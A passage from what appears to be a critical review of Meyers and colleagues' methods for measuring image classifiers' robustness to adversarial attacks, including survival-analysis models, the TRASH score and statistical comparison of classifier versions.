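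The 99.83% is hard to believe. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10, or 50 errors in 10,000 images. The 2023 study's ResNet, after 20 passes through the training images, would have made only 17. Chance can't explain the difference, because the 95% interval for 17 errors is about 10 to 27. The figure may come from training images, or from the defence that withholds uncertain answers, since Meyers and colleagues excluded the images it didn't answer when they calculated its accuracy. They don't say which network the figure belongs to. An evaluator shouldn't quote it as a result for ordinary test images without rerunning the experiment.

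### What the attacks were allowed to change

Meyers and colleagues ran one trial for each combination of settings, and the confidence intervals in their charts cover the spread between these trials. Every trial used the same 100 images, so if those images happened to be unusually easy to attack, the intervals would not reflect this. A 95% interval that accounts for the sampling of images would run from 71% to 87% for 80 successes in 100 attacks.

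It's also unclear which perturbation set the 80% refers to. Meyers and colleagues say they limited changes to one byte, the storage space for a single colour value. Read literally, this allows one colour value to change by up to 255 steps. It could also mean one brightness step for every pixel. Neither reading fits the attacks as described. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces an error and has no fixed limit. The Threshold attack had a limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 8 steps, and the Pixel attack could give up to 16 pixels any value.

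The problem with the patches is their size. On a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest covers about 31 pixels and could pass for a speck of dirt, but the largest replaces the whole image. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is then "mostly useless", yet their interval for the Patch attack combines all five sizes they tried. An evaluator can use only the results for patches that leave the object recognisable.

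None of the study's experiments measures a real disturbance, such as a dirty or wet lens. The closest one tests a defence that adds random noise to the training images, which raised the error on unaltered images by a factor of ten or more. That result shows the effect of noisy training, not how well an ordinary network classifies images from a noisy camera. The assumption that attacks simulate accidental failures therefore remains untested.

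### The argument that the gap is too large to matter

Meyers and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Not all noise makes a classifier worse, and they leave the distance between test error and attack error to later work. They used two reference networks and don't claim to have tested the best available. None of their attacks is provably the fastest, so they warn against treating the result as an absolute measure of the true failure rate.

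The researchers argue that none of this changes their conclusion, because both ends of the range miss the standards by many orders of magnitude. They add that a slow attack only makes the reported failure rate too low, which strengthens their case.

The first part of this answer works for test error. With 4 errors in 10,000 images, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the error rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per image, or about 15 errors an hour at 30 images a second. SIL 1, the least strict level, allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If the test images represented the operating distribution and every error were dangerous, the MNIST network would miss even SIL 1 by a factor of more than a million, which is too large a gap for any correction of units to close. If the CIFAR-10 accuracy is too high, as seems likely, the case against that network is even stronger.

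But this calculation uses no attack, so the attack rate doesn't help to refute the target, however high it is. Anyone with the 10,000 unaltered images could have reached the same conclusion in a second of computing time.

The attack rate may not be an upper bound on the true failure rate. If the attacks were too weak or too slow, the reported rate is below the worst case, and the true failure rate could exceed it. The attacks in this study were weak by later standards, with only 10 iterations and no adaptation to defences that round or blur the output. This doesn't change the verdict on these networks, but it would matter a great deal for classifiers that might pass, and only those need the method.

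### From failure rates to survival times

*A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, a 2024 follow-up by Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, replaces the single rate with a curve. It uses survival analysis, which is used in industrial quality control and in medicine, for example to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here, *T* is the computing time until an attack produces a wrong label, and the survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that an image is still classified correctly after *t* seconds of attack.

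The hazard *h*(*t*) is the rate at which images fall at time *t*, counting only those that have survived until then. The two are linked by

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*).

If the hazard is a constant λ, then *S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*), and the best estimate of λ is the number of failures divided by the total time under attack. This estimate is the 2023 measure, so it fully describes an attack only if the attack's chance of success stays the same from one second to the next. The thesis also uses the reciprocal, which it calls the "time to failure", for example 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625 seconds.

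To compare networks, Meyers and colleagues use accelerated failure time models, which stretch or compress a baseline curve *S*₀:

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*/φ), with φ = exp(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …).

The *x* values are properties such as the number of layers, the size of the perturbation or the strength of a defence, and the fitted θ values measure how much each one affects survival time. If half the images survive for 0.5 seconds in the baseline and a change gives φ = 2, half survive for 1 second after the change.

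They fitted several such models to tens of thousands of experiments with ResNets of 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiments covered six attacks and four kinds of defence, and each attack again had 100 images and at most 10 iterations. On held-out CIFAR-10 results, the constant-hazard model's predicted failure probabilities were off by 0.19 on average, while those of a Weibull model, whose hazard can rise or fall over time, were off by 0.02. The constant-hazard model did better on a standard score that balances fit against complexity, so the evidence is mixed, but predictions that are off by an average of 19 percentage points are a poor basis for a safety claim.

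The models also separate effects that the 2023 measure combined. Deeper networks survived longer, but according to the analysis this was due more to the time they take to label an image than to any resistance to attack. An evaluator who looked only at failures per second would have concluded that the extra layers made the network safer.

Meyers and colleagues then divide the training time per image by the expected survival time and call the ratio the TRASH score. A score above 1 means that fooling the network takes less time per image than training it, and they would discard such a network. Suppose training on 50,000 images takes an hour, or 0.072 seconds per image. If an attack needs half a second, the score is 0.14 and they would keep the network, but if it needs only 10 milliseconds, the score is 7.2 and they would discard it.

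One advantage of this ratio over failures per second is that a graphics card twice as fast halves both times and leaves the score unchanged. But a developer can halve the score by training for half as long, even if the resulting network is just as easy to fool. The score compares a developer's computing effort with an attacker's, so it is little use for assessing a car that faces dust and low sun but no attacker.

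In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) include hardware as a factor in their models, along with batch size, the number of training passes and test accuracy. They compared several types of graphics card and found that newer ones shortened training, but that the increases in cost and power use far outpaced the small gains in accuracy. Including the card in the model is a clear improvement on leaving its effect hidden in the denominator. Meyers summarises the work as showing that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without loss of accuracy. But if robustness means survival time, a slower card increases it even when every attack still succeeds. To judge the claim, a reader needs the share of successful attacks on each card.

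No survival model so far connects time in the laboratory to time on the road. Meyers and colleagues compare their approach to testing a motor with vibration and heat. Engineers can predict the motor's working life from such a test if they know how many hours of normal use correspond to an hour on the test rig. Nobody knows how many hours of driving correspond to a second of PGD. There may be no such number, because a motor wears out in much the same way on the rig as in use, while an attack looks for images that the camera may never take. The factor φ only compares one tested configuration with another, so it doesn't supply this conversion.

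### Comparing two versions of a classifier

Meyers and colleagues also propose a more modest use for the method, as a quick and reliable way to compare two models. This use holds up best, provided the evaluator counts images instead of failures per second.

Their own comparison formula shows why. They calculate the relative change in the failure rate as (λ_control − λ) ÷ λ, where λ_control belongs to the undefended network and a positive result is an improvement. Suppose a new version takes twice as long to run but gives every image the same label. The attack still succeeds on 80 of 100 images, now in 100 seconds instead of 50, so the rate falls from 1.6 to 0.8 per second and the formula reports an improvement of 100%. The share of successful attacks correctly shows no change. (The formula is also lopsided, because halving the rate scores +100% while doubling it scores only −50%.)

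Attacking the same 100 images each time, as Meyers and colleagues did, makes the comparison more sensitive. The evaluator can ignore the images on which both versions give the same result and look only at those that changed. Suppose the attack succeeds on 80 images with the old version and on 70 with the new one:

| Images that only the old version gets wrong | Images that only the new version gets wrong | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
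|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |

The probabilities assume that the versions are equally good, so an image whose result changes is equally likely to change in either direction. The attack error drops by ten points in both rows, but only the first is reasonably good evidence of an improvement. Results for single classes are much less certain. With ten images of cats, 8 successes are consistent with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%. Meyers and colleagues also suggest using the method to find the kinds of object that a network handles badly, but 100 images are too few for that.

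Meyers and colleagues are confident in such comparisons because failure rates were fairly consistent across defences and settings, but they also report that a small change in settings can drastically alter how well an attack or defence works. The evaluator should therefore use the same attacks on both versions, with the same perturbation set and number of iterations, and adapt the attacks only if a version hides its gradients.

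For the pedestrian classifier, such a test could run overnight after each round of training. If the attack error for dust rises from 5% to 15%, an engineer has a reason to check the new weights before anyone drives with them, and a list of images to start from. Engineers still need the test error on unaltered images to decide whether to release the new version, since it may have become more accurate in ordinary daylight while becoming easier to attack.
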